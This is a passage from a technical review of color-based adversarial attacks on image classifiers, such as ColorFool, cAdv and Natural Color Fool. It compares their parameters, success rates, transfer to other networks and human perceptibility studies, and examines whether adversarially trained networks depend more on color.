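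The unrestricted attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 images and Inception-V3 on 96.1% of ImageNet photographs. The stricter version succeeded on 88.8% and 86.8%. According to the table captions, the ImageNet attack had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, but the paper's text describes the CIFAR-10 attack that way instead. Aydin and colleagues left out pictures with little color, including 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the rates don't apply to all photographs.

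In a study with ten photographs and 77 participants, people judged the two images to be the same in 77.5% of pairs with a chroma-shifted image, compared with 87.0% of identical pairs and 50.5% of pairs with an image altered by StAdv, which moves luminance along with color. Aydin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two attacks to the eye's greater sensitivity to distortions in luminance, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi consider changes in lightness less noticeable than changes in color. Both may be right about their own attacks. Displacing luminance distorts fine detail, which people see mainly through differences in brightness, but ReColorAdv can lighten a whole area evenly and leave its edges in place.

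A chroma-shifted image has the same luminance as its original, so the two look the same in grayscale, apart from small errors where the new colors fall outside the range a screen can display. Converting images to gray would therefore undo nearly all of the attack, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the ImageNet photographs.

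### A separate change at every pixel

Other attacks change every pixel independently and use color perception only to decide which changes count as small. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) illustrates why perception matters with a solid green square. Random noise of up to 15 steps is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue channel. An equal limit on every channel therefore allows some visible changes and forbids some invisible ones.

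They replace RGB distance with CIEDE2000, a formula fitted to people's judgments of color difference. With its usual settings, the distance between two colors is

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)]

where ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colorfulness and hue. The S terms adjust the weight of each difference, and R_T accounts for an interaction between colorfulness and hue. The attack squares ΔE at each pixel, adds up the squares, and takes the square root to get a total distance D. It then minimizes D + λm.

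Finding a good λ for each image is slow, so a faster version alternates between two goals. While the classifier is still right, the attack changes the image to increase the error. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack reduces the color distance until the classifier is right again, and then goes back to increasing the error. It keeps the misclassified image with the smallest color distance.

With the largest search budget, the perceptual attack and a standard attack that minimizes RGB distance both fooled Inception-V3 on all 1,000 photographs. The perceptual attack made larger RGB changes but placed them where people are less likely to see them. Its total color distance was 41% smaller than the standard attack's (68 instead of 114), while its RGB distance was 33% larger. Its largest change to any channel was about 16 steps, compared with 8 for the standard attack.

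This attack is designed to hide its changes, not to test whether a classifier uses color as evidence. It can alter lightness and shift two neighboring pixels of the same color in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues avoid global color shifts and filters because these allow too few possible images for a strong attack.

### Why fewer parameters give better evidence

A parameter is a number the attacker can choose. The table compares how many parameters each attack has for a CIFAR-10 image 32 pixels wide and a photograph 299 pixels wide.

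| Attack | Parameters, 32-pixel image | Parameters, 299-pixel image | Luminance fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 2 | 2 | No |
| Color film | 4 | 4 | No |
| Channel mixing | 9 | 9 | No |
| ACE, 64 pieces | 192 | 192 | No |
| ReColorAdv, CIELUV grid | 49,152 | 49,152 | No |
| Chroma-shift | 2,048 | 178,802 | Yes |
| Perceptual color distance | 3,072 | 268,203 | No |

An attack with many parameters can add up many tiny effects. Suppose a photograph contains 10,000 red pixels, and a small step toward orange at any one of them raises or lowers the classifier's error by 0.001. An attacker who can choose a direction for each pixel can make every step raise the error, for a total increase of 10. If all the pixels have to move toward orange together and each is equally likely to raise or lower the error, most of the effects cancel, and the total change is typically around 0.1. A uniform change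 can match the per-pixel attack only if nearly all the pixels affect the error in the same direction, in which case the classifier would be responding to the color of the whole area rather than to fine noise.

Results with adversarially trained networks fit this reasoning. Training against pixel changes barely helped against the two-parameter hue shift, which still succeeded about 90% of the time. It helped much more against ReColorAdv. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, a network trained against pixel changes was more accurate under ReColorAdv (50.6%) than one trained against ReColorAdv itself (45.8%).

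Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with stronger versions of the attacks. Training against pixel changes raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 0.2% to 20.1%, but training against their color filter raised it only to 8.5%. Accuracy under the filter rose from 7.1% to 16.5% with pixel training and to 54.0% with filter training. ReColorAdv therefore seems to exploit much the same weakness as a pixel attack, while the filter exploits a different one.

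The size of the changes could also explain why pixel training helps more against ReColorAdv than against hue shifts, since ReColorAdv's changes are closer in size to those the network has already seen. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varies the number of parameters while keeping the size of the changes the same.

In a side experiment, Laidlaw and Feizi replaced the single function in RGB with a separate function for each channel, much like ACE's curves. Assuming they kept 25 grid points per axis, this reduced the parameters from 46,875 to 75. An undefended network's accuracy under attack rose only from 8.2% to 9.3%, so most of the attack's success in RGB did not require thousands of parameters. In CIELUV, the same restriction raised accuracy from 4.4% to 8.4%.

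The parameter count can also overstate an attack's freedom. ReColorAdv has more parameters than a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, but most of its grid points are irrelevant to any one picture, and the smoothness penalty discourages neighboring points from moving independently. How independently the attack can change pixels depends on the picture. In a cartoon with five flat colors, it can make only five different changes. In a small photograph where all 1,024 pixels differ slightly in color, the rule that equal colors stay equal has no effect, so only the limit on each color's movement and the smoothness penalty restrict the attack.

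Because chroma-shift keeps luminance fixed, it proves that color information alone can change a classifier's answer, but not that the classifier relies on an object's typical color. If the attack moves the colors of a strawberry by less than a pixel, the strawberry is still red, so the classifier can't be failing because the object has lost its typical color. More likely, the attack exploits many small sensitivities to the exact arrangement of color. Inception-V3 relied only modestly on color, keeping 86% of its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs in gray. Its worst-case sensitivity to color was nearly complete, though, since chroma-shift fooled it on 96% of the colorful photographs.

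The best evidence of color dependence would come from an attack that has few parameters and also keeps luminance fixed, and none of the attacks in the table does both. One way to build such an attack is to take the color coordinates from the proposed color-bias test, u = R − Y and v = B − Y, and rotate them by the same angle a at every pixel:

u′ = u cos a − v sin a

v′ = u sin a + v cos a

The attacker would choose only the angle, and colors that a screen can't display would have to be faded toward gray, as in that test. Errors then couldn't be explained by changes in lightness or by separate pixel changes adding up. The classifier would be either using the object's color or reacting to strange colors, and the wrong classes it picks would help to show which.

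## Attacks that recolor objects plausibly, and whether people notice

An attacker can make a large color change less noticeable by choosing a color that the object could really have. A red curtain can turn blue without looking odd, but a face can't. ColorFool, cAdv and Natural Color Fool all use this idea. Believable colors would also make these attacks better tests of whether a classifier depends on color, because strange-looking images could not explain its errors. Only human viewers can settle whether the colors are believable. Fazlija and colleagues showed people images from cAdv and Natural Color Fool, and the viewers usually judged them to be edited, although the papers introducing both attacks had described the images as natural-looking.

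### ColorFool: a few random shifts at fixed lightness

Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, protect the parts of a picture where people would notice a wrong color. The attacker needs to know only which class the target network predicts. The attack has six steps:

1. Run a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the kind of thing it shows, and mark people, vegetation, water and sky.
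2. Convert the picture to CIELAB. Only the two color axes will change, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow), while lightness stays fixed.
3. Leave people as they are. For vegetation, water and sky, draw random shifts within limits that keep vegetation between green and yellow, and water and sky between green and blue.
4. Draw one random shift for everything else, from the full range of both axes.
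5. Multiply all the shifts by n/N, where n is the number of the trial and N is the maximum number of trials, and apply them.
6. Stop if the predicted class changes. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The limits in step 3 depend on the region's colors. If the a values of a lawn run from −40 to −10, the shift can be anything from −88 to +10. A shift of −88 would move the greenest pixel to −128, the end of the scale, and a shift of +10 would move the least green pixel to 0, where green ends.

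The attacker chooses at most eight numbers, and only two if the picture contains no plants, water or sky. Because ColorFool has so few numbers to choose and is designed to keep lightness fixed, it comes close to the kind of attack that would give the best evidence of color dependence. It falls short because large shifts often produce colors that a screen can't display, and clipping them to the displayable range can change their lightness. For example, moving white 60 units toward red and then clipping it leaves a pink with a lightness of 89 instead of 100.

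On ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled ResNet-50 91.7% of the time, ResNet-18 93.4% and AlexNet 99.5%. Success rates on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of scenes were between 96% and 100%. A version that protected no regions fooled ResNet-50 on 94.8% of the ImageNet photographs, so leaving people's colors unchanged and keeping the sky blue lowered the success rate by only about 3 points.

The new colors may not determine which wrong class the network predicts, however. Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the attack 500 times on each of 13 photographs. Although the colors were random, ResNet-50 predicted the same wrong class in most runs on a given photograph. If the class depended on the new colors, it should have varied with them. More likely, the small color shifts in the early trials change the prediction to whichever class was already a close second.

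### cAdv: steering a colorization network

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) takes the new colors from a colorization network, which is trained to add natural colors to gray pictures. The network receives the picture's lightness, the correct colors at a few points (hints), and a mask marking those points. It returns the color values a and b for every pixel. The attacker also needs the target classifier's weights to calculate how a change in the colors affects the score of a chosen wrong class.

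The simplest version of the attack changes the weights of the colorization network, and the results look unrealistic. When the target class was golf cart, a picture of a pretzel turned greenish all over, and photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass. When the target class was tench, a fish, a gray road under a car turned blue. Bhattad and colleagues report that the new colors often match those common in the target class. The attack changes the weights only to raise the score for that class, so the match suggests that the classifier associates the class with those colors. The paper gives examples but no counts, and its explanation for the blue road, that the classifier detects a tench in the sea, is doubtful because tench are freshwater fish.

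To get natural colors, they leave the colorization network alone and change only the hints and the mask. They also try to keep the original colors in places where a wrong one would stand out:

1. Blur the a and b channels slightly and sort the pixels into eight clusters of similar color.
2. At each pixel, take the probabilities p that the colorization network assigns to the possible colors, and compute their entropy, −Σ p log p.
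3. Average the entropy over each cluster, and sample 50 hints from the original colors of the four clusters with the lowest averages.
4. Adjust the hints and the mask in small steps until the classifier predicts the target class and its confidence has nearly stopped changing.

Entropy measures how widely the network spreads probability across possible colors. It is 0 if the network assigns all the probability for a road to gray, and log 4, or about 1.39, if it assigns equal probability to four colors for an umbrella. The hints therefore keep the road near gray and leave the umbrella's color free to change. More hints keep the picture closer to the original, but with 500 hints the colors often became unrealistic again, because the attack had to match every hint while also fooling the classifier.

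On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, cAdv made ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 predict the chosen wrong class 99.8% of the time, and VGG19 every time. The hue-shift attack succeeded at this on only 1.2% of ImageNet pictures, which is unsurprising because it searches over just two numbers and there are a thousand possible classes.

Like chroma-shift, cAdv keeps lightness fixed but lets the attacker choose up to three numbers at every pixel, two for the hint and one for the mask. The colorization network smooths the result, but many small effects could still add up. Bhattad and colleagues also noticed patches in which the color changes while the luminance does not. In natural photographs, a border between colors is usually also a border between light and dark, so they suggest that classifiers have never seen such patches. Errors caused by these patches would be reactions to an unfamiliar pattern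 and would not show that the classifier relies on an object's usual color.

### Natural Color Fool: colors from a library

*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the target network and can't query it. The attacker recolors images to fool a substitute, a different network whose weights are available, and hopes that they will also fool the target.

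1. Build a library from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each of 150 kinds of things, it holds 20 color distributions that occur in real photographs.
2. Segment the picture, draw a distribution for each kind of thing in it, and mix them in proportion to the area each covers.
3. Recolor the picture so that its average color and the spread of its colors match the mixture.
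4. Do this for 50 random draws and keep the version that gives a wrong class the largest lead on the substitute.
5. Use the substitute's gradients to adjust the recoloring in 15 small steps.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times and keep the best result.

The recoloring in step 3 is a single formula for the whole picture:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

Here x is the color of a pixel in CIELAB, μ is the average color of the picture, and μ_H is the average color of the mixture. T is a 3 by 3 matrix chosen to give the picture's colors the same covariance as the mixture's. With a single channel, T would be the ratio of the two standard deviations, as in the color transfer of the proposed color-bias test. The attack changes lightness as well as color, because T acts on both.

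Because T is the same for every pixel, the formula can't ensure that each object gets the color meant for it. Suppose a picture is half grass, with an a value of −40, and half red car, with +40, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 40. If the colors drawn from the library are green for the grass (−40) and gray for the car (0), their mixture has an average of −20 and a standard deviation of 20. The formula then gives 0.5 × (−40) − 20 = −40 for the grass and 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0 for the car, as intended. But dry grass at 0 and a green car at −40 would give a mixture with the same average and standard deviation, so the formula would still produce green grass and a gray car. Using distributions from real objects therefore doesn't guarantee that each object receives a realistic color.

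The attack fooled the substitute networks themselves on 92.9% of images for ResNet-18, 93.3% for VGG-19, 92.7% for MobileNet-v2 and 83.8% for Inception-v3.

### Images that fool other networks

Attacks that exploit one network's quirks seldom work on another, so an attack that works on several networks suggests that they share a weakness. Yuan and colleagues compared six color attacks on 1,000 photographs. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified when the attacker used only ResNet-18 to design the attack. ViT-S and DeiT-S are vision transformers.

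| Images | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 16.1 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| Hue shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 17.3 |
| ACE | 99.4 | 26.0 | 18.3 | 21.6 | 9.1 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 22.9 | 35.5 | 9.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 32.8 |

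These rates include images that the networks misclassified before the attack. ColorFool and ACE raised DeiT-S's error by only about 3 percentage points, while Natural Color Fool raised ResNet-50's by 59.

Most of this success doesn't depend on fine-tuning the image for the substitute, because large changes of color scheme confuse many networks. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, fine-tuning without the color library fooled ResNet-50 on 14.2% of images. Choosing the most harmful of 50 color schemes, with no fine-tuning or repeats, fooled it on 33.0%, and the full attack on 47.7%.

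Bhattad and colleagues found less transfer for cAdv. Images made for ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 28.6% of the time and VGG19 31.0%, compared with 17.3% and 13.0% for a standard pixel attack. ColorFool's transfer depends on which network the images were made for. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, images made for ResNet-50 fooled AlexNet 59.2% of the time, but images made for AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 only 11.4% of the time. Fooling a more accurate network usually takes a larger change, which is more likely to affect other networks too.

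The hue-shift attack also transfers better than ColorFool. Images made for ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 54.0% of the time with the hue shift and 34.8% with ColorFool. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to the hue shift's large color changes across the whole picture, including regions more informative for the classifier. The size of the changes probably matters more than their location, because ColorFool without protected regions reached only 36.2%. The hue shift uses the whole color wheel from the first trial, while ColorFool starts with small shifts. The hue shift also changes luminance, which may help it fool other networks.

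When Fazlija and colleagues reran the hue-shift attack on ImageNet, the recolored images fooled other networks much less often, probably because the rerun used only easy photographs.

### The same images in gray

Yuan and colleagues also converted the attacked images to grayscale before passing them to VGG-19. They treat this as a test of one of several possible defenses, but it also helps separate color from brightness, because an attack that works through brightness should still work in gray. They created the attacked images using Inception-v3. The last two columns show results after subtracting VGG-19's errors on unaltered images.

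| Images | Errors in color (%) | Errors in gray (%) | Added by attack, color | Added by attack, gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.4 | 26.7 | | |
| Hue shift | 45.8 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 6.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9 | 34.4 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| ACE | 24.1 | 30.8 | 12.7 | 4.1 |
| cAdv | 23.4 | 27.8 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 31.1 | 20.4 | 4.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7 | 37.9 | 46.3 | 11.2 |

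ReColorAdv did almost as much harm on grayscale images as on color ones, which supports what Zhao and colleagues suspect, that it works mainly through brightness. The other attacks lost between two thirds and nine tenths of their effect in grayscale. Hosseini and Poovendran did not run this control for their hue shift. Changes in luminance can explain only about a fifth of the errors the hue shift added, and the rest required color.

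The subtraction is rough, because a picture that VGG-19 already misclassifies in gray can't count as an additional error. The results also cover only errors that carried over from Inception-v3 to VGG-19. They show that color caused most of these errors, but not whether VGG-19 was using color as evidence for a class or reacting to strange colors.

### How SCOOTER tested human viewers

ColorFool and Natural Color Fool used NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate the quality of a photograph, instead of asking people whether the images looked natural. On ImageNet, ColorFool's images for ResNet-50 scored 5.24, and the originals scored 5.23. These scores don't show whether people would notice the recoloring, because an obviously edited photograph can still be attractive.

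SCOOTER, the study by Fazlija and colleagues that included the ImageNet rerun of the hue shift, tested directly whether people notice such changes. It covered the hue shift, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and three attacks that use diffusion models (image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step), but not ColorFool.

The 346 participants came from Prolific, a service that recruits people for online research. They had to be fluent in English, report normal color vision, answer all five items of a color-vision test correctly, and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Anyone who failed two of six attention checks during the main task was excluded. Of the 128 people invited to the hue-shift experiment, 74 remained after 17 failed the color-vision test, 16 failed the comparison of pairs, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons.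 Some of those who failed the color-vision test were probably careless, since many missed the item that contained no digit.

Each participant rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 images from a single attack, one at a time and in random order, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The images were chosen at random, so a participant did not necessarily see both versions of a photograph. Participants had no time limit and spent about six to eight seconds on each image.

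The instructions told participants to rate unnatural coloring as a modification, showed examples of filters and other edits, and warned that real indoor photographs can look yellowish. The study therefore measured whether people can detect an alteration when they are looking for one, and someone scrolling past the same picture might miss it.

| Attack | Method | Images that fooled the network (%) | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, untouched | Gap |
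|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | Color | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Color | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Color | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible if the mean ratings differ by at most 0.2, a margin based on how much ratings of untouched photographs varied between random groups of participants. Every attack far exceeded that margin. Participants rated images from cAdv and Natural Color Fool, which were designed to look natural, lower than those from the simple hue shift. Natural Color Fool often tinted the whole picture strongly, as one might expect from a formula that treats every pixel alike, and cAdv left distinct patches of color.

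This doesn't prove that the hue shift is harder to notice in general. People rated only images that had fooled the network, and the hue shift fooled it on just 14% of the photographs, which may have been the ones that needed the least change. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92%, including many photographs on which the hue shift failed. Apart from cAdv, the more often an attack succeeded, the lower people rated its images. A fair comparison would use only photographs on which all the attacks succeeded.

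Automatic measures did not predict the human results. Yuan and colleagues report a NIMA score of 4.94 for Natural Color Fool and 5.03 for untouched pictures. In SCOOTER, Natural Color Fool ranked first of the six attacks on eight other measures combined, but people gave it the lowest rating. ColorFool's good NIMA score is therefore weak evidence that its colors look natural.

### An earlier study with the opposite result

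Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on people and found that they could barely tell its images from real photographs. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 598 workers saw pairs of an original and an altered picture for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the altered picture half the time. They chose it 47.6% of the time for the best version of cAdv, 42.7% for the worst, and 47.3% for the version with four clusters, which SCOOTER also used.

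Careless answers would pull the score toward 50%, but they can't easily explain a score of 47.3%. If attentive workers chose the altered picture only 10% of the time, about 93% of all answers would have to be guesses for the total to reach 47.3%.

The pictures probably differed more. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, while SCOOTER attacked an adversarially trained one. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling the tougher network required more obvious changes. The longer viewing time and the explicit warning about colors may also have helped SCOOTER's participants. So SCOOTER doesn't refute the earlier result for images made against ordinary networks. A direct test would show both sets of images to the same people under the same conditions.

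### Noticing the change and naming the object

Whether a recolored image still counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition. Hosseini and Poovendran require only that people see the same object while the classifier's answer changes. Fazlija and colleagues set three conditions for adversarial examples without a limit on pixel changes:

1. The label that people most often give stays the same.
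2. The classifier, which was right about the original, no longer gives that label.
3. The average human rating of how real the images look changes by no more than a set tolerance, 0.2 in their study.

A green school bus that everyone calls a bus but that looks edited meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Hosseini and Poovendran would count it as an adversarial example, but Fazlija and colleagues would not. The third condition applies to an average over many pictures, so an attack can pass even if one picture in ten is an obvious fake. If the other nine look as real as the originals and the fake's score drops from 1 to −1, the average falls by exactly 0.2, which the condition allows.

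The broader definition is better for studying color dependence. A person who notices the green paint and still says "bus" has used information that the classifier ignored or gave too little weight. For security, the better definition depends on who sees the picture. A garish image can get past an automatic filter that nobody supervises, but it may not get past a human moderator.

SCOOTER's participants did not name the objects, so the study did not test the first condition. The condition probably holds for most images made by the color attacks, because these attacks leave outlines largely in place and people in Tanaka and Presnell's experiments made few errors on objects in unnatural colors. It is less certain for classes that differ mainly in color, such as lemons and limes, and for ACA, whose images Fazlija and colleagues describe as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.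 An experimenter could check this by asking one group of people to name the object in each altered image and another group to rate how real the image looks.

The low ratings weaken one argument for color dependence. If the new colors had looked natural, unfamiliar colors could not have explained the classifiers' errors. But the images from cAdv and Natural Color Fool looked edited, at least when the target was an adversarially trained network, so unfamiliar colors could still explain those errors. It is unclear whether the same is true of ColorFool.

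### Colors on printed objects

All these attacks edit image files. Fooling a camera would require paint or printed fabric, whose colors change with the ink and the lighting. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses patterns of irregular patches in a fixed set of printable colors. The attack moves the patches but can't alter the colors, and it targets detectors, which locate people in a picture, rather than classifiers. On the clothes of computer-generated people, the patterns lowered a detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, to between 0.26 and 0.29, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for random patterns in the same colors. Repainting a pattern with a different set of colors removed nearly all of the effect, while altering a single color changed the score by at most about 0.17. Small printing errors in one color might therefore have a limited effect, but the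 experiments did not test colored lighting, which shifts every color at once. They were also entirely digital, so whether the patterns would work on real cloth is unknown.

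## Color dependence in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training against small pixel changes gives a network little protection against hue shifts, and it may even increase the network's dependence on color. This is surprising because the same training makes networks depend less on texture and more on shape. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on adversarial examples. On the style-transfer images from the texture-bias experiment, these networks had an average shape bias of 67%, compared with 25% for standard networks of the same designs. The main evidence that adversarial training may increase color dependence comes from two tests by Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*.

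### Coarse features survive small pixel changes

An attacker who can make only small changes can erase a faint, fine pattern but can hardly move the average color of a picture. Chen and colleagues limited the total size of the change, √(Σδ²), instead of the change δ to each value. Raising the average red of a 224 × 224 photograph by d takes a total change of at least 224d. With their limit of 3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, d can't exceed 3/224, or about 0.013. If two classes differ by 0.2 in average red, the attack can close less than 7% of the gap. But if faint stripes cover the whole red channel, alternately 0.01 above and below their surroundings, their total size is only 2.24, so the attack can erase them. Adversarial training therefore makes the stripes useless as evidence and leaves average color almost as useful as before.

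The same reasoning applies to other coarse features, such as an object's broad outline, so it can explain a shift toward both shape and color. It also fits the finding in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that adversarial training makes networks more robust to fine-grained image corruptions and less robust to coarse ones. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) suggests that adversarially trained networks may rely too heavily on a few coarse features.

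The attacks used in adversarial training may also change color less than brightness. In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020), the adversarial examples for all 5,000 images differed from the originals more in luminance than in either color channel. A network trained on such examples is exposed to smaller changes in color than in brightness. Aydin and colleagues report that their chroma-shift attack, which changes only color, still works against defenses based on adversarial training.

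Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a more general reason why adversarial training can encourage the use of incidental cues. They analyze a linear model that predicts y from features x with weights θ. The worst attack of size ε turns the squared error into

(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)²

If the attack's total size is limited, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose four features carry the same information. Putting a weight of 1 on one of them gives ‖θ‖ = 1, while putting a weight of 1/4 on each gives ‖θ‖ = 1/2, so the attack does half as much damage. Training therefore favors spreading the weights, even onto features that are only correlated with the right answer.

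With a separate limit on each value, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models. Spreading the weights then helps only if the additional features vary more than the original one, because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight.

Moayeri and colleagues also added an artificial color cue to CIFAR-10 by tinting most images in five classes slightly red and most images in the other five slightly green. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, and this gain was up to four times as large as the gain on unattacked images. The test images had the same tints as the training images, so the experiment shows that a color cue can help a network withstand attacks, but not that networks trained on ordinary photographs use color in this way.

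### Classifying pictures by their average color

In their first test, Carletti and colleagues replaced each test image with a plain rectangle of its average color. The table gives percent accuracy for standard networks and for networks adversarially trained with three limits on the total size of the attack: 0.5, 1 and 2 for the two CIFAR datasets, and 0.5, 3 and 5 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Standard | Lowest limit | Middle limit | Highest limit | Chance |
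|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.0 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.40 | 2.76 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, Wide ResNet-50 ×2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, Wide ResNet-50 ×4 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

The CIFAR-10 result is the clearest. A network that gave the same answer for every rectangle would score exactly 10%. The adversarially trained networks scored higher, so they must have matched some colors to the right classes. The standard network scored slightly below 10%.

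From average color alone, the standard ResNet-50 classified 132 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images correctly, and the one adversarially trained with the highest limit classified 214. Giving the same answer for every image would get 50 right. The difference between the networks is too large to be explained by the choice of images, but it is only 0.16 percentage points. The adversarially trained network scores 56.1% on intact photographs, so average color alone gives it less than a hundredth of its usual accuracy.

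Networks trained with a limit on each value show a weaker pattern. ResNet-50's accuracy on the rectangles was between 0.31% and 0.36% for five such limits and did not rise steadily as the limit increased. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' analysis, in which a limit on total size encourages the use of incidental cues more than a limit on each value does, although the differences here amount to only a few dozen images.

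A plain rectangle is also unlike anything in the training photographs. A standard network might output nearly the same few labels for all rectangles because it detects no edges or texture in them, yet still use color whenever an object is present. Carletti and colleagues' test measures whether a network can classify by average color alone, not how much weight it gives color in a normal picture. The test also lacks an upper limit for comparison. A small classifier trained only on the three average color values would provide one, showing how much of the available information the networks use.

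### Adding a colored border

The second test keeps the picture and adds a red, green, blue or white border. On ImageNet, a border five pixels wide covers less than 9% of the image, yet it reduced accuracy more than twice as much for adversarially trained networks as for standard ones. The drop in accuracy also varied more with the border's color for adversarially trained networks.

A person would easily recognize the object inside such a border, so the errors are a real weakness. But color may not be the only cause. The border also hides the edge of the picture and adds four long, straight lines. Carletti and colleagues averaged the results for white borders with those for the three colors, although white has no hue. Even the differences in results between borders could come from brightness, since pure blue is much darker than white.

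The border is also a much larger change than any used in training. On a mid-gray photograph, a pure red border five pixels wide changes 4,380 pixels by 0.5 in every channel. This change has an L2 norm of about 57, compared with a training limit of at most 5. It shifts the average of each channel by about 11 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, while an attack within the limit of 5 could shift all three averages by only about 3 steps. A network that relies on average color could therefore withstand every training attack and still fail when a border changes that average.

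But adversarially trained networks are also more sensitive to some changes that don't alter the average color. When Carletti and colleagues arranged four full-size copies of each photograph in a grid, these networks again lost more accuracy than standard ones. The researchers suggest that the networks may expect the object near the center. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that rotating photographs by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-50s by as much as 50%. The border result may therefore reflect a general weakness to large changes, as well as or instead of a dependence on color.

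### Do these networks fall back on simple features?

Carletti and colleagues attribute the color results to a loss of capacity. In adversarially trained networks, more of a layer's feature maps are nearly identical to one another. More are also positive almost everywhere for every image, so the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has almost no effect on them. Both changes reduce the variety of patterns a layer can represent, and the network may then rely on simple features such as color.

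If limited capacity were the cause, wider networks should depend less on color. The average-color results are mixed, since accuracy on the rectangles rises from ResNet-18 to the widest network with a limit of 3 but falls with a limit of 5. Carletti and colleagues also found that the networks' internal features contain information that the final layer doesn't use. Retraining only that layer on ordinary images raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained with a limit of 2 from 64.4% to 72.2% on unattacked images, but lowered its accuracy under attack from 33.4% to 20.4%. Some useful features had apparently gone unused because they were easy to attack, not because the network lacked the capacity for them.

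Chen and colleagues' study of individual units supports the idea of a shift toward simple features. They used images in which people had labeled regions with about 1,400 concepts, such as "dog", "striped" or a color, and gave each unit the label whose regions best overlapped the places where the unit was active. Adversarial training increased the number of color detectors by 102% in GoogLeNet and 117% in AlexNet. GoogLeNet lost 20% of its object detectors. In AlexNet, detectors for dogs, cats and people became rarer, and detectors for sky and ceilings became more common.

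A network can have more color detectors without relying more on color. The ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet also had more color and texture detectors than a standard one, although color is a poor clue to the class in those images. Many first-layer edge filters in adversarially trained networks were black and white, while those in the standard AlexNet were colorful.

Removing color also didn't hurt these networks notably more than standard ones. Chen and colleagues reduced photographs to pure black and white, with no grays, and tested the standard and adversarially trained versions of each network on pictures that both had originally classified correctly. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 still recognized 53.9% of them, compared with 17.0% for the standard one. For AlexNet, the figures were 35.3% and 20.1%, and for GoogLeNet they were nearly equal. The result doesn't isolate the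 effect of color, because these images also lose most of their texture, which favors networks that use shape, but a network that depended mainly on color could not have done so well.

### A hue test from 2026

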